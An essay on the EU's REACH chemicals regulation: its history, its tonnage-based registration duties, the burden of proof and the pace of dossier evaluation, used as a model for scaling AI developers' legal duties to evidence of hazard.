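# The EU's REACH chemicals regulation as a model for scaling AI duties to evidence of hazard

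## What REACH is and why it replaced the older chemicals law, 1967 to 2006

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemicals. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it on 18 December 2006, and it came into force on 1 June 2007. Companies that make or import a chemical must supply data about it, and larger quantities require more data. Companies may also need permission to keep using chemicals with especially harmful properties, and the EU can ban them.

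REACH's design bears on whether the legal duties on AI developers should grow as evidence of hazard grows. This approach is appealing because nobody has to settle in advance how dangerous the technology is, and developers of harmless systems avoid the heavier rules. But it works only if somebody gathers the evidence, and somebody has to decide what companies may do in the meantime. The EU's older chemicals law handled both badly, and REACH tried to fix these problems.

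### The four steps

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it by sending a registration dossier, a file of data on the substance, to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. The amount of data depends on the company's tonnage band, and the bands start at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. According to a European Parliament summary of the law, companies may not make or import the chemical in the EU without a registration.

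Some substances then go through evaluation. In a compliance check, ECHA's staff examine whether a dossier contains the data the law requires, and they can order the company to fill any gaps. National authorities separately investigate substances they suspect of posing a risk.

Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern (SVHCs), which meet hazard criteria in Article 57 of REACH, such as causing cancer. ECHA keeps a public Candidate List of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a substance from that list to the Authorisation List (Annex XIV of REACH), and after a set date nobody may use it without permission.

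A restriction bans or sets conditions on making, selling or using a substance, and the EU lists it in Annex XVII of REACH. Five national authorities proposed the broadest restriction so far in January 2023. It would cover PFAS, thousands of very persistent compounds also called "forever chemicals".

Authorisation and restriction run side by side and are not successive steps towards a ban. The recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), open restriction to nearly every substance in the law's scope, so the EU can restrict a chemical that has never been on the Candidate List. A substance can also be subject to both procedures at once. When the EU wants a total ban, it moves the substance from the Authorisation List to the list of restricted substances, because there would be no point in inviting applications that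 the Commission could never grant. Restriction is the older procedure, dating from 1976, but the Commission's first plan for REACH derived the acronym from registration, evaluation and authorisation alone.

### Hazard, risk and the burden of proof

Toxicologists distinguish hazard, a substance's capacity to cause harm regardless of who is exposed to it, from risk, the chance and severity of harm once exposure or use is taken into account. Vaughan (2014), in *Post Legislative Guidance and European Chemicals Regulation under REACH*, borrows an example from Bill Durodié. Salt is toxic at high doses and all food contains it, so a rule against toxins would ban all food. Risk is the better guide to what deserves a ban, but it is harder to establish. A laboratory can test for hazard, but estimating risk also requires knowing who uses the chemical, how, and how much of it escapes. In the 1990s, national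 assessors often could not establish all the relevant uses of the chemicals they studied, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper, or formal policy statement, that set out the plan for REACH.

A legal duty can start when something reaches a certain quantity or size (a volume trigger), has a harmful property (a hazard trigger), or poses a demonstrated risk (a risk trigger). REACH uses all three at different steps.

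Lawyers also divide the burden of proof into the burden of producing evidence, which is the duty to generate data and hand it over, and the burden of persuasion, which lies on the party that loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. REACH moved only part of the burden of proof from government to industry, though commentators often describe it as moving the whole. Registration gave companies the burden of producing evidence on almost everything they sell in quantity. The burden of persuasion moved only for authorisation, where the applicant must show that the risks are adequately controlled or that the benefits outweigh them. An authority that wants a restriction still has to make the case for it.

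How much a delay hurts a company then depends largely on what it may do before the authority rules. If the company can keep selling, it loses nothing by the delay, but if it must stop, it could lose the product.

| Step | What starts it | Who has to show what | Default while undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Volume: one tonne a year per company | The company supplies data; ECHA checks that the dossier is complete | No sale before registration |
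| Evaluation | ECHA's selection of dossiers, or a suspected risk | The company supplies missing data on request | Sale continues |
| Authorisation | Hazard: the substance is an SVHC and on the Authorisation List | The applicant must convince the Commission | Use stops on a set date, unless a timely application is pending |
| Restriction | Risk, in most cases | The authorities must show a risk that needs action | Sale continues |

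Most of this vocabulary carries over to AI. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, and several laws, including the EU's AI Act, use it as a threshold. Compute plays the same role in those laws as tonnage does in REACH. A developer can count it before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is at best a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards, which makes it a hazard trigger. A safety case is a developer's structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. A law that required one before release would put the burden of persuasion on the developer, much as authorisation puts it on the applicant.

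### New and existing substances

The EU's first chemicals law was a 1967 directive on classifying, packaging and labelling dangerous substances. A 1976 directive let the Community, the EU's predecessor, restrict particular chemicals. A 1993 regulation covered the evaluation of older substances, and a 1999 directive covered the labelling of mixtures. Vaughan describes these four as the general framework before REACH. The rules for a substance depended mainly on when it had first gone on sale.

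Substances that reached the market after 18 September 1981 counted as "new", and their makers had to notify the authorities and test them before selling more than 10 kilograms. More tests were required at 100 kilograms, then at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The tests covered mainly acute effects at low volumes and added long-term exposure, reproductive harm and cancer at high volumes. By 2001 there were about 2,700 new substances. The Commission judged that this part of the system had worked, and reported that about 70% of the new substances were dangerous in some way.

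Chemicals already on sale by the dividing date were classed as "existing" substances. Companies had declared 100,106 of them, and they made up more than 99% of the total volume of chemicals on the market. No law required systematic testing of them, and they stayed on sale unless an authority showed why they should not. The Commission estimated in 2001 that companies were selling about 30,000 of them in amounts above one tonne.

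The split between old and new chemicals had no basis in toxicology. It also gave companies a reason to stick with old chemicals, since they could sell thousands of tonnes of one without tests, while a new and perhaps safer one needed tests at 10 kilograms. Concawe (2006), the environmental research body of the European oil companies, noted that notifications of new substances had fallen well below the number in the United States. Concawe had an interest in saying so, but the Commission agreed that the burden of notification had hindered innovation.

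In 1993 the Community tried to deal with the backlog through the Existing Substances Regulation. *Historical Legislation* (2012), a chapter from a manual by the Institute for European Environmental Policy, describes the procedure. Companies that made or imported more than 1,000 tonnes of a substance a year had to submit the hazard data they could obtain, but did not have to run new animal tests. The deadline was June 1994 for about 1,900 listed substances and June 1995 for the rest. Companies that made or imported 10 to 1,000 tonnes had until June 1998 and had to report little more than quantity and use. The Commission and a committee then drew up priority lists, and each listed substance went to one member state for a full risk assessment. Manufacturers then had 12 months to fill gaps in a basic set of tests, and any further testing needed a committee decision. If the assessors found a risk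 that called for a ban, they had to analyse the ban's advantages and drawbacks and possible replacements for the substance. The Commission then had to propose separate legislation under the 1976 directive.

Few chemicals completed this process. The four priority lists published between 1994 and 2000 held 42, 36, 32 and 31 substances, 141 in all, out of roughly 2,700 that companies produced in high volumes. Counts of how many were finished vary with the date and the definition of "finished". A Commission text reproduced in EUbusiness' *REACH EU chemicals policy Q&A* gives final reports for about 70 substances since 1993, while IEEP counts 28 for which the Commission had published conclusions by 2004. The same IEEP chapter lists only three directives that restricted substances as a result, in 2002 and 2003, covering short-chain chlorinated paraffins, two brominated flame retardants, and nonylphenol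 with its ethoxylates.

In the White Paper, the Commission mostly blamed the way the old law divided responsibilities. National authorities assessed the chemicals, although companies knew them better. Each assessment had to cover every dangerous effect, every exposed population and every part of the environment, which the Commission considered the main cause of delay. Companies further down the supply chain knew how people used the chemicals but did not have to provide any information. For the great majority of substances, which were on no priority list, authorities could demand tests only after showing that a substance might present a serious risk, which was close to impossible without test results.

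Existing substances stayed on sale during assessment, which made all of this worse. As the Commission put it, the system "rewarded" delay with a longer time on the market. Companies usually supplied data when it would help them avoid a restriction. Assessors then concluded that they needed more information, which delayed a decision further. Two years later, the Commission repeated in its impact assessment for REACH that the system had put too much of the burden of proving risk on public authorities.

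Phthalates, which soften plastic, show how slowly the process moved even without strong resistance. In 1997 the European vinyl manufacturers themselves asked for faster assessments of five phthalates because parents were worried about soft toys that children chew. In December 1999 the Commission banned the chemicals in such toys for three months and proposed a permanent ban. The Council agreed to the permanent ban in principle only in September 2004 and reached a common position in April 2005. Meanwhile, the Commission kept renewing the temporary ban for more than five years.

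### The American version of the problem

The United States had one law for new and existing chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. It ran into much the same difficulty because, as Sachs (2009) argued in *Jumping the Pond*, it produced little information but required a great deal of it before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could act. Companies did not routinely have to supply toxicity data for the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market before 1979. To order tests, the EPA had to find either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and that substantial amounts reached people or the environment. In practice, the first finding often required a quantitative risk assessment, which is hard to do without the data the agency wanted to order. Sachs calls this a Catch-22. A test rule took between two and ten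 years to complete and then had to survive review in court. The EPA ordered tests for fewer than 200 of the existing chemicals.

Bans were harder still, because the agency had to weigh hazard, exposure and cost, and then choose the "least burdensome" measure that would work. In 33 years it restricted five chemicals under its main power to do so. Its last attempt in the period Sachs covers was a 1989 rule against most uses of asbestos, issued after ten years of hearings and with a record of 100,000 pages. The hazards of asbestos were very well documented, but a federal appeals court set the rule aside in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, faulting the cost-benefit analysis and the breadth of the ban.

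Sachs was arguing for European-style reform, and his article shows it, but his counts come largely from the US Government Accountability Office and other writers use the same ones. Adelman (2010), in *A Cautiously Pessimistic Appraisal of Trends in Toxics Regulation*, adds that the EPA also reviewed more than 45,000 new chemicals. Companies only had to hand over the safety data they already had, so most of these chemicals came with little or none. Yet the EPA took some kind of action on about 3,800 of them, and in some 1,700 cases the manufacturer withdrew the chemical. Most of the actions were lighter than a ban, so the 3,800 are not directly comparable with the five restrictions. Still, the agency did much more about chemicals that had yet to reach the market than about those already on it, which suggests that the default mattered at least as much as the standard of proof.

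Congress reformed the act in 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA can now order tests when it needs them to evaluate a chemical, without first finding a risk. The reform also removed the "least burdensome" requirement.

### The White Paper of 2001

EU environment ministers discussed chemicals policy at an informal meeting in Chester, England, in April 1998. The Commission finished a review of the four laws that November. In February 1999 it met with more than 150 regulators, scientists, companies and campaigners, and in February 2001 it published the White Paper.

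The Commission proposed one system for new and existing substances. Companies would register every substance above one tonne a year and assess its risks themselves. Authorities would examine all substances above 100 tonnes, and those in smaller quantities that gave cause for concern. Substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, along with certain persistent pollutants, would need authorisation for each use. The Commission expected about 30,000 registrations and thought 80% of the substances would need nothing more. About 5,000 would need evaluation and 1,400 would need authorisation. It also proposed a faster procedure for restrictions. To deal with delay, the new central agency could close an assessment without test results that a company held back, and recommend measures as strong as a total ban.

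The Commission gave two reasons for the change. Some diseases, such as testicular cancer in young men and allergies, had become much more common, and little was known about most chemicals on sale. Vaughan doubts the first reason, because nobody had shown that chemicals caused the rise, as the Commission itself admitted, and because REACH assesses substances one at a time, while people are exposed to mixtures. The lack of data was enough on its own to justify collecting it.

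REACH rests on a second principle besides the precautionary principle, which people often treat as its foundation. Under the Commission's version of the precautionary principle, authorities should act to prevent harm when there is reliable evidence that a substance may be harmful but scientists are still unsure of the nature or size of the damage. This requires some evidence to start from, and for thousands of existing chemicals there was none. Article 1(3) of REACH begins with the other principle, that manufacturers, importers and downstream users (companies that use chemicals in their own work) must ensure that the substances they make, sell or use do not adversely affect human health or the environment. It then adds that the precautionary principle underpins the law's provisions. The duty to produce data follows from the first of these statements, so companies must produce data whether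 or not anyone suspects their products. Precaution plays a larger role at the authorisation step, where a hazard is already known.

### Why tonnage

A volume trigger gets around the Catch-22 because the duty to test depends on a number the company already has in its books, so no official needs to suspect a hazard first. The lawmakers' stated reason, in recital 34, was that volumes "provide an indication of the potential for exposure" of people and the environment. They also considered cost. The Commission estimated that basic testing would cost about €85,000 per substance, the next level €250,000 and the highest €325,000, with a total of about €2.1 billion up to 2012 for all 30,000 existing substances. A company that sells two tonnes of a substance a year cannot recover such sums, so recital 25 ties the duty to quantities large enough for a company to carry the burden. Volume was also familiar,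 because the older rules for new substances had used it since 1981.

Volume is sometimes a poor measure of exposure. A factory may use thousands of tonnes of a chemical inside sealed equipment and expose almost nobody, while a few tonnes of another may go into toys. Tonnage is also counted per company, so ten firms that each import nine tonnes have to supply less data than one firm that imports ninety. The Commission recognised both problems in 2001. It proposed lighter testing for well-contained intermediates (chemicals that a factory turns into other chemicals), and wanted authorities to be able to ask for more tests when the combined volume of several companies was well above the next threshold. It also wanted substances with suspect properties, or in consumer use, to come early in the timetable whatever their tonnage.

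### The bargain, 2001 to 2006

Few people defended the old system, but there was disagreement over what should trigger the heavier duties. In *CEFIC supports objectives of the white paper on the EU Chemicals Policy*, Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, backed the White Paper's aims but insisted that the new policy be based on risk assessment, and objected to the added bureaucracy. Greenpeace International welcomed the single system but thought the plan would still fail to provide a high level of protection. *EU White Paper*, an issue paper in the archive of a US House committee, predicted a major impact on US companies that exported to Europe.

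The Parliament leaned towards the environmental side at this stage. Inger Schörling, a Swedish Green, drafted its response. According to the European Parliament's *Human health, environment, sustainable development* (2001), her committee wanted the EU to phase out any substance of very high concern as soon as its hazard was known, unless its use was essential and there was no safer alternative. Industry wanted action to be triggered by risk instead of hazard. The European Parliament recorded that the full chamber approved her report in November 2001 by 242 votes to 196, with 35 abstentions.

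The Commission published its proposal in October 2003, and three years of bargaining followed. Vaughan reports that members of the Parliament proposed more than 4,000 amendments at the first reading, and that lobby groups, governments and campaigners produced 41 impact assessments between them. The Parliament held its first vote in November 2005, the Council reached a political agreement the next month, and both approved the final text in December 2006. Günter Verheugen, the industry commissioner, called it "possibly the most controversial and complex piece of legislation in European history".

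The final law required less data than the Commission had planned in its 2001 White Paper, and the largest cut was in the lowest tonnage band. The White Paper proposed requiring data on health and environmental effects for every substance from one tonne upwards, mostly from tests without animals. Under recital 34 of the final law, companies must supply new data of this kind in the band from 1 to 10 tonnes only for priority substances, and for the rest there are incentives to volunteer it. The Commission estimated that about 20,000 of the 30,000 substances were in that band, so most of the chemicals in the system could be registered without closing the old gap in knowledge.

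The final text also required less evaluation. The Commission had planned for authorities to examine the data on all 5,000 or so substances above 100 tonnes. Instead, ECHA examines companies' proposals for new tests but checks only a percentage of registrations for compliance. Polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, were left out of registration and evaluation until a practicable way could be found to identify the risky ones. The timetable was still 11 years long, as in the White Paper, but it started later, so the last deadline slipped from 2012 to 2018.

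The outcome on authorisation was mixed. The Commission had first proposed to permit uses that presented "negligible" risk, but the final rules adopted the looser standard of adequate control. They also left out the essential-use test that Schörling's committee had wanted. Environmental groups did get a wider list of hazards, which now included persistent substances that build up in living things, a category the Commission had put off in 2001. Every applicant must also analyse the alternatives, and one who relies on economic benefits can succeed only where no suitable alternative exists. Industry kept the requirement that authorities demonstrate a risk before restricting a substance.

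Writing in 2010, Adelman expected that for most chemicals REACH would be more a change in rhetoric than in substance. He accepted that regulators have to use stand-ins such as quantity sold, because the real risks are unknown and costly to find out. But he thought that tiers and the freedom to use alternative test methods give companies room for evasion. His evidence was mainly the history of drug regulation in the United States, where agency discretion had softened the effect of shifting the burden to manufacturers. He had no European results to draw on, because the first registration deadline was not until December 2010.

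## Registration, 2007 to 2018: duties that grow with tonnage

Under Article 5 of REACH, titled "No data, no market", a company may not make a substance in the EU or sell it there until it has registered the substance, unless an exemption applies. The detailed rules, in Title II of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, took effect on 1 June 2008, according to IEEP's *Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals* (2022). Vaughan reports that by 2007 public authorities had tested less than 1% of the chemicals on the market, and that industry voluntarily tested only 80 substances between 1995 and 2005.

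### From dossier to sale

Each company that manufactures or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it. A manufacturer outside the EU can appoint an "only representative", a person or firm inside the EU that takes over the importers' duties. Companies that make or import finished objects must register a substance in them if the total exceeds one tonne a year and the objects release it by design, as a scented eraser releases fragrance.

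Companies that sell the same substance must find each other before they register it. Those that pre-registered an existing substance between 1 June and 1 December 2008 got more time to register and joined a forum to exchange data. One company, the lead registrant, submits the hazard classification, study summaries and any proposals for new tests on behalf of the group. Each of the others then submits its own identity, quantities and uses. A company may submit its studies separately, with an explanation, if joint submission would be disproportionately costly or would reveal sensitive business information, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data. Sharing data keeps companies from paying for the same test twice and reduces the number of animals used. A company that registers later can refer to the earlier studies, but generally needs permission from the firms that submitted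 them.

ECHA then has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete and that the company has paid the fee. It had until three months after a registration deadline to check dossiers on existing substances that arrived in the two months before it. Under Article 20, this check does not cover "the quality or the adequacy of any data or justifications submitted". ECHA staff do look at some parts by hand, including the identity of the substance, the reasons for leaving out tests and the safety report, but they treat this as separate from checking whether the dossier complies with the law. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for supplying it, and a company that misses this deadline loses the registration and the fee.

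If ECHA raises no objection within the three weeks, the company may start or continue making or importing the substance, so ECHA never has to approve it.

### What each tonnage band adds

The data requirements are cumulative. Annex VII, from one tonne, requires data on physical and chemical properties such as melting point and flash point, and a few toxicity tests, including one for mutations in bacteria and one on water fleas. Annex VIII, from 10 tonnes, adds a 28-day animal study, a screening test for reproductive harm and a short-term test on fish. Annex IX, from 100 tonnes, adds 90-day animal studies, tests for harm to unborn young and long-term tests on aquatic life. Annex X, from 1,000 tonnes, adds fuller studies of reproduction and, where the uses and earlier results warrant it, a cancer study.

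Companies must examine the existing evidence before they run new tests. Under Article 13, they can fill gaps with test-tube methods, computer models or data on similar substances, under certain conditions. They may leave out some of the animal tests required from Annex VIII upwards if they show that their control measures keep exposure low.

For the two highest bands, "no data, no market" overstates the rule. A company that registers 100 tonnes or more does not have to complete the long-term studies before registering. It can submit a proposal for them, which must include a time schedule under REACH Online's *Annex IX*, and sell the substance while ECHA examines the proposal. Some studies take three or four years, according to Cefic's *What it takes to prepare and maintain a REACH registration dossier*. Lawmakers chose tonnage as a sign of likely exposure, yet some of the most important results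 for the highest-tonnage chemicals can arrive years after registration.

In the lowest band, a company that registers an existing substance must supply the full Annex VII data only if the substance meets criteria in Annex III. Otherwise it supplies just the physical and chemical data, plus any other relevant information it already has. The criteria cover substances that models or other evidence suggest may cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or may persist and build up in living things. They also cover substances with other suspected hazards whose uses spread them widely, especially among consumers. The company applies the criteria itself. As in the American Catch-22, a company must test for toxicity only if there is already some sign of it, but the EU version is milder because a computer prediction can be enough and no official has to establish a risk.

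From 10 tonnes, Article 14 also requires a chemical safety report. The company assesses the hazards to health and the environment, physical hazards such as explosion, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. It must estimate exposure for every use it has identified and judge the risk only if it finds a hazard on the law's list. It must also apply measures that adequately control the risks it finds. Tonnage therefore determines whether a report is required and hazard determines how far it goes, but the company itself decides whether there is a hazard.

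### One firm at five volumes

Suppose a firm imports an old chemical with no known or suspected hazard. The table lists the firm's duties at five annual import volumes during the transition to full registration. The fees are the standard rates for a large company registering alone, from *Fees for registrations submitted under Article 6, 7 or 11* (2015). Companies that registered jointly paid a quarter less.

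| Imports a year | Deadline | Data | Safety report | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 tonnes | None | None | No | None |
| 5 tonnes | 2018 | Physical and chemical properties, and other relevant data to hand | No | €1,739 |
| 50 tonnes | 2018 | Annexes VII and VIII | Yes | €4,674 |
| 500 tonnes | 2013 | The same, plus test proposals for Annex IX | Yes | About €12,500 |
| 1,500 tonnes | 2010 | The same, plus test proposals for Annexes IX and X | Yes | About €33,000 |

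At 0.8 tonnes the firm sends ECHA nothing, but a restriction or an authorisation requirement would still apply to it because neither has a tonnage floor. If its imports grow from 5 to 50 tonnes, it must immediately tell ECHA what additional information it needs. It also pays €2,935 under *Fees for the update of registrations under Article 22* (2015). This is the difference between the two registration fees, so registering at the lower tonnage first saves it nothing in fees.

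Fees are small next to the testing costs that the Commission estimated in 2001. Cefic puts the whole dossier at €50,000 to €2 million, including studies, fees and the cost of running a consortium. Afera, the trade association for adhesive tape makers, gives a range from €1,000 to almost €1 million, with the top figure for a lead registrant. Both associations represent companies that bear these costs, but their wide ranges are plausible because the number of firms sharing the costs varies so much. In the 2018 round, 214 companies registered ethanol, while the only importer of an obscure dye would have to pay for everything.

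The lawmakers tried to get more data from companies in the lowest tonnage band by waiving the registration fee for those that supply the full Annex VII set. This saves a company importing 5 tonnes a year at most €1,739, a weak incentive when the tests can cost tens of thousands of euros.

### The three deadlines

Companies had to register existing substances by 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending on volume and known hazard. The deadline was the end of November 2010 for substances they handled at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. The threshold for that deadline was only 100 tonnes for substances classified as very toxic to aquatic life with possible long-term effects, and one tonne for those classified as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. Companies had until the end of May 2013 to register other substances from 100 tonnes a year, and until the end of May 2018 to register the rest from one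 tonne.

The imaginary importer of 5 tonnes would therefore have had to register in 2010 if the authorities had already classified its chemical as a carcinogen under the old law. A carcinogen that nobody had identified could stay on sale at 5 tonnes until 2018 without a dossier. Companies had to register new substances before selling them, as ECHA explained in its figures for the 2013 deadline. Substances that companies had notified under the pre-2007 rules counted as registered.

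### Exemptions

REACH exempts some substances from registration because other laws cover them, as with medicines and food additives, and others because legislators knew enough about them to consider the risk minimal. Three further exemptions cover large parts of the chemical industry's work.

Under Article 9, a company that makes or imports a substance for research on products or processes, such as trial production in a pilot plant, does not have to register it for five years. There is no tonnage limit, but the company may make or import only as much as the research needs. It must tell ECHA who it is, what the substance is, how much it expects to use and which customers will take part. It may begin two weeks later unless ECHA objects. It supplies a hazard classification only if it has one. ECHA can require that only staff of the listed customers handle the substance, in reasonably controlled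 conditions, that none of it reaches the public and that the company collects what is left over. ECHA can extend the exemption by five years, or by ten for medicines in development and for substances that never go on the market.

This exemption is reasonable if research exposes few people, which is usually true of a chemical in a pilot plant. The reasoning would be weaker for an AI developer that tests a powerful model on its own systems, because such a model could cause some harms without being on sale.

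Intermediates, which factories turn into other chemicals, need only a light registration if the company confirms that it keeps them rigorously contained throughout their life cycle. It then submits the data it already has and need not run new tests, though it must also supply the Annex VII data for any intermediate it transports in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year. Without this confirmation, which is again the company's own statement, the full requirements apply.

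Polymers are exempt from registration. ECHA explains that there are potentially very many of them, and that toxicologists generally regard them as of low concern because their molecules are so large. Polymers can still be subject to authorisation and restriction. The exemption also does not cover monomers, the small molecules from which manufacturers build polymers. Under Article 6(3), a company that makes or imports a polymer must register any monomer that makes up at least 2% of the polymer's weight and totals at least one tonne a year, unless a supplier has already registered it.

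### The S.P.C.M. case

A French maker of polymers for water treatment, a German distributor, an English importer and an American holding company brought an early challenge to registration over the monomer rule. According to the summary in *Case C‑558/07, S.P.C.M. and others* (2009), they relied on two expert opinions from a Dutch research organisation. They argued that a monomer loses its own chemical character when it reacts to form a polymer, and that polymers are generally stable and safe, so it was pointless to exempt the polymer and register its ingredients. They also said that the rule discriminated against importers, who depend on foreign suppliers to tell them what a polymer contains.

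An English court referred the questions to the Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2009 that Article 6(3) covers reacted monomers, the reading the companies had called absurd. According to Heselhaus's case note, the Court also held that the rule breached neither proportionality nor equal treatment. On proportionality, it allowed the legislature broad discretion in an area that involves political, economic and social choices and complex assessments. It would strike down only a measure that was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. On equal treatment, it accepted that importers were in a harder position but found the identical duty justified, since a lighter one would have favoured them over EU manufacturers.

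The companies' scientific argument was serious, but the Court could reject it without finding that reacted monomers were dangerous. EU lawmakers could require data on a whole class of substances without first proving a risk from each. The American court that set aside the asbestos rule in 1991 had been far more demanding, but it was reviewing an agency's ban under a statute that required the least burdensome measure. The Court of Justice was reviewing the legislature's own choice, and a duty to supply information costs a company much less than a ban.

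### What companies registered

Over the whole period, companies submitted 88,319 registrations for 21,551 substances, according to *Registration post 2018 dossier updates*, a presentation by the ECHA scientist Braunschweiler. The Irish regulator HSA reported that 13,620 companies took part, in its notice *21 551 chemicals on EU market now registered*. The old system had produced published conclusions on a few dozen substances in a decade, so registration greatly increased the basic information available.

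ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018) reports that the total fell short of the projected 30,000 substances, although the number of dossiers came close to the predicted 90,000. Each substance therefore had about four registrants on average, rather than the three implied by the forecast. Companies may have dropped chemicals with few sellers because few companies could share the cost, or the 2001 estimate may have been too high. Braunschweiler notes that the final count was similar to the number of substances on the US market. Some firms may also have sold substances without registering them, a concern that the European small-business association UEAPME raised repeatedly, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these factors mattered.

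The last round was the largest, with 33,363 dossiers. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 32,515 completed registrations by the end of August 2018, covering 10,708 substances, 7,462 of them registered for the first time. ECHA had rejected about 1% of the dossiers. It had also accepted 562 requests for more time from companies whose Annex VII or VIII data were not ready, so even the basic data were sometimes missing at the deadline.

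The widest gaps are in the lowest tonnage band. Drafters had already cut the exposure assessment and a second mutagenicity test from its requirements, according to a study for the German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. The campaign group ClientEarth, in *No data, no market* (2023), wants companies in this band to test for long-term toxicity, persistence and effects on the hormonal, nervous and immune systems, and to write a safety assessment. It calls tonnage an "unfit" trigger because a substance can disrupt hormones at any volume. Similarly, a compute threshold in an AI law would miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. The shortage of hazard data became a problem again when authorities turned to PFAS.

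ClientEarth also objects that companies may describe the uses of a chemical too vaguely for anyone to estimate exposure, and that they update only about 10% of registrations each year. The 10% figure is hard to interpret, since many dossiers may have nothing new to add. ClientEarth also cites the European Environment Agency's claim that of about 26,000 registered substances, "maybe 500 are truly studied, tracked and understood". That is a rough guess against a very high standard, but it does show that registering a chemical falls far short of understanding its effects.

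More testing would mean using more animals. Stoykova (2025) reports in *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* that the Commission first estimated REACH would require 2.6 million, and that the number has already doubled. She argues that authorities still treat animal studies as the standard and are reluctant to accept alternatives, although the law permits animal tests only as a last resort. She also doubts that the results justify using so many animals, citing an analysis of 2,366 drugs in which animal tests predicted human toxicity barely better than chance. That analysis covered medicines, so it does not settle how well the tests work for industrial chemicals, but it raises the possibility that a company could supply everything the annexes require and still leave the authorities with a poor guide to harm.

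### How far the burden moved

Registration moved the burden of producing evidence onto companies. After the deadlines, a company that had sold an unstudied chemical for decades could not lawfully sell a tonne of it without a dossier.

Registration did not shift the burden of persuasion. A company could sell a substance without an official first accepting that it was safe or that the studies were sound. The company chose the studies, classified the hazards and wrote the safety report. Article 10 requires it to indicate which parts of the dossier an experienced assessor has reviewed, but does not require such a review. An AI law would divide the burden in the same way if developers had to file a safety document and could then release the model unless the regulator found the document incomplete.

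There is a good case for this division. ECHA had until 31 August 2018 to check the 33,363 dossiers of the last round for completeness, and ethanol, sodium hydroxide and aluminium were among the substances that appeared most often. If companies had needed to persuade officials about each substance, thousands of ordinary products would have had to wait, possibly for decades, judging by the old system. But careless dossiers went through the same check as careful ones, received the same kind of registration number and cost less to prepare. The main deterrent was the chance that ECHA would later examine the data in a compliance check, when the substance was already on sale.

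## Evaluation, 2009 to 2026: how many dossiers were checked and what was found

Evaluation is when officials first judge whether a company's safety data are good enough. By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked about 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5% of the total, according to *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group. It usually found something missing. AI developers use "evaluation" to mean testing a model, but REACH officials run no tests of their own. They review the data companies submit and can order more.

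### Checking a dossier and investigating a substance

Articles 40 to 54 of REACH govern ECHA's compliance checks and the member states' investigations of suspect chemicals, called substance evaluations. ECHA also rules on companies' proposals for long-term animal tests. Its deadline for proposals that arrived by June 2018 was June 2022, so a company could sell a high-volume chemical for four years before ECHA had to rule on the proposed study of its long-term effects.

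A substance evaluation can go ahead whether or not the dossiers are complete. ECHA and the national authorities choose candidates by hazard, exposure and tonnage. They can add up the tonnage of all registrants, which partly makes up for counting each company's tonnage separately at registration. The national authority then has 12 months to draft a request for more information, and it can ask for tests that are not in any of the annexes. ECHA adopts the request once the other member states have had a chance to object.

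By ECHA's count, national authorities concluded 268 substance evaluations between 2012 and 2025, and called for further EU regulation in 137 of them. These chemicals were already under suspicion, so a share of about half is unsurprising and can't be generalized to all chemicals. A call for regulation has no effect until an authority starts a separate procedure, such as a restriction. In December 2025 ECHA presented a project to review the measures that past evaluations had proposed, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

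New evaluations have become rare, averaging 7.2 a year from 2021 to 2025, compared with 24.2 conclusions a year. These figures are from ECHA's fourth five-yearly report on REACH, published in June 2026, as cited in CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*, which attributes the difference to authorities clearing a backlog.

### One check from start to finish

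Take again the firm that imports 500 tonnes a year of an old chemical. Suppose it left out the study of harm to unborn young and argued instead that a similar chemical had proved harmless, a method called read-across. ECHA selects the dossier because its screening suggests a gap, or because the chemical belongs to a group that worries the authorities. REACH then sets these time limits:

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
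|---|---|---|
| Draft decision listing the missing data | ECHA | 12 months from the start of the check |
| Comments on the draft | The firm | 30 days |
| Proposals to change the draft | Member states | 30 days |
| Agreement on a disputed draft | Committee of member states | 60 days, after up to 15 days for ECHA to refer it |
| Tests | The firm | A deadline in ECHA's decision |
| Review of the new data | ECHA | No limit in Article 42 |
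| Penalties | National authorities | Depends on national law |

If the committee cannot agree unanimously, the Commission decides. Otherwise, ECHA can issue the order after about 16 months if every time limit is used in full. Some long-term tests then take another three or four years. The firm also has three months to appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal, and an appeal suspends the order. The data may therefore arrive five years or more after the check began, though the firm should have supplied it, or at least proposed to generate it, when it registered.

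The firm can keep selling all this time, because neither an open check nor a finding of missing data suspends its registration. If it stops importing when the draft arrives, its registration lapses and ECHA cannot normally request more information from it. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so an order on this timetable would come too late to matter.

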